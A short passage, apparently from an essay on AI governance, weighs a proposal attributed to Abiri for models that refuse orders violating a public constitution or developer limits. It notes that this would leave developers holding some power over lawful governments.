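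A country could have a model refuse orders that violated either the public constitution or its developer's limits. The leader would then have to win over or replace the developers as well. But the developers would keep some of the power over lawful governments that Abiri's proposal was supposed to give to the public.
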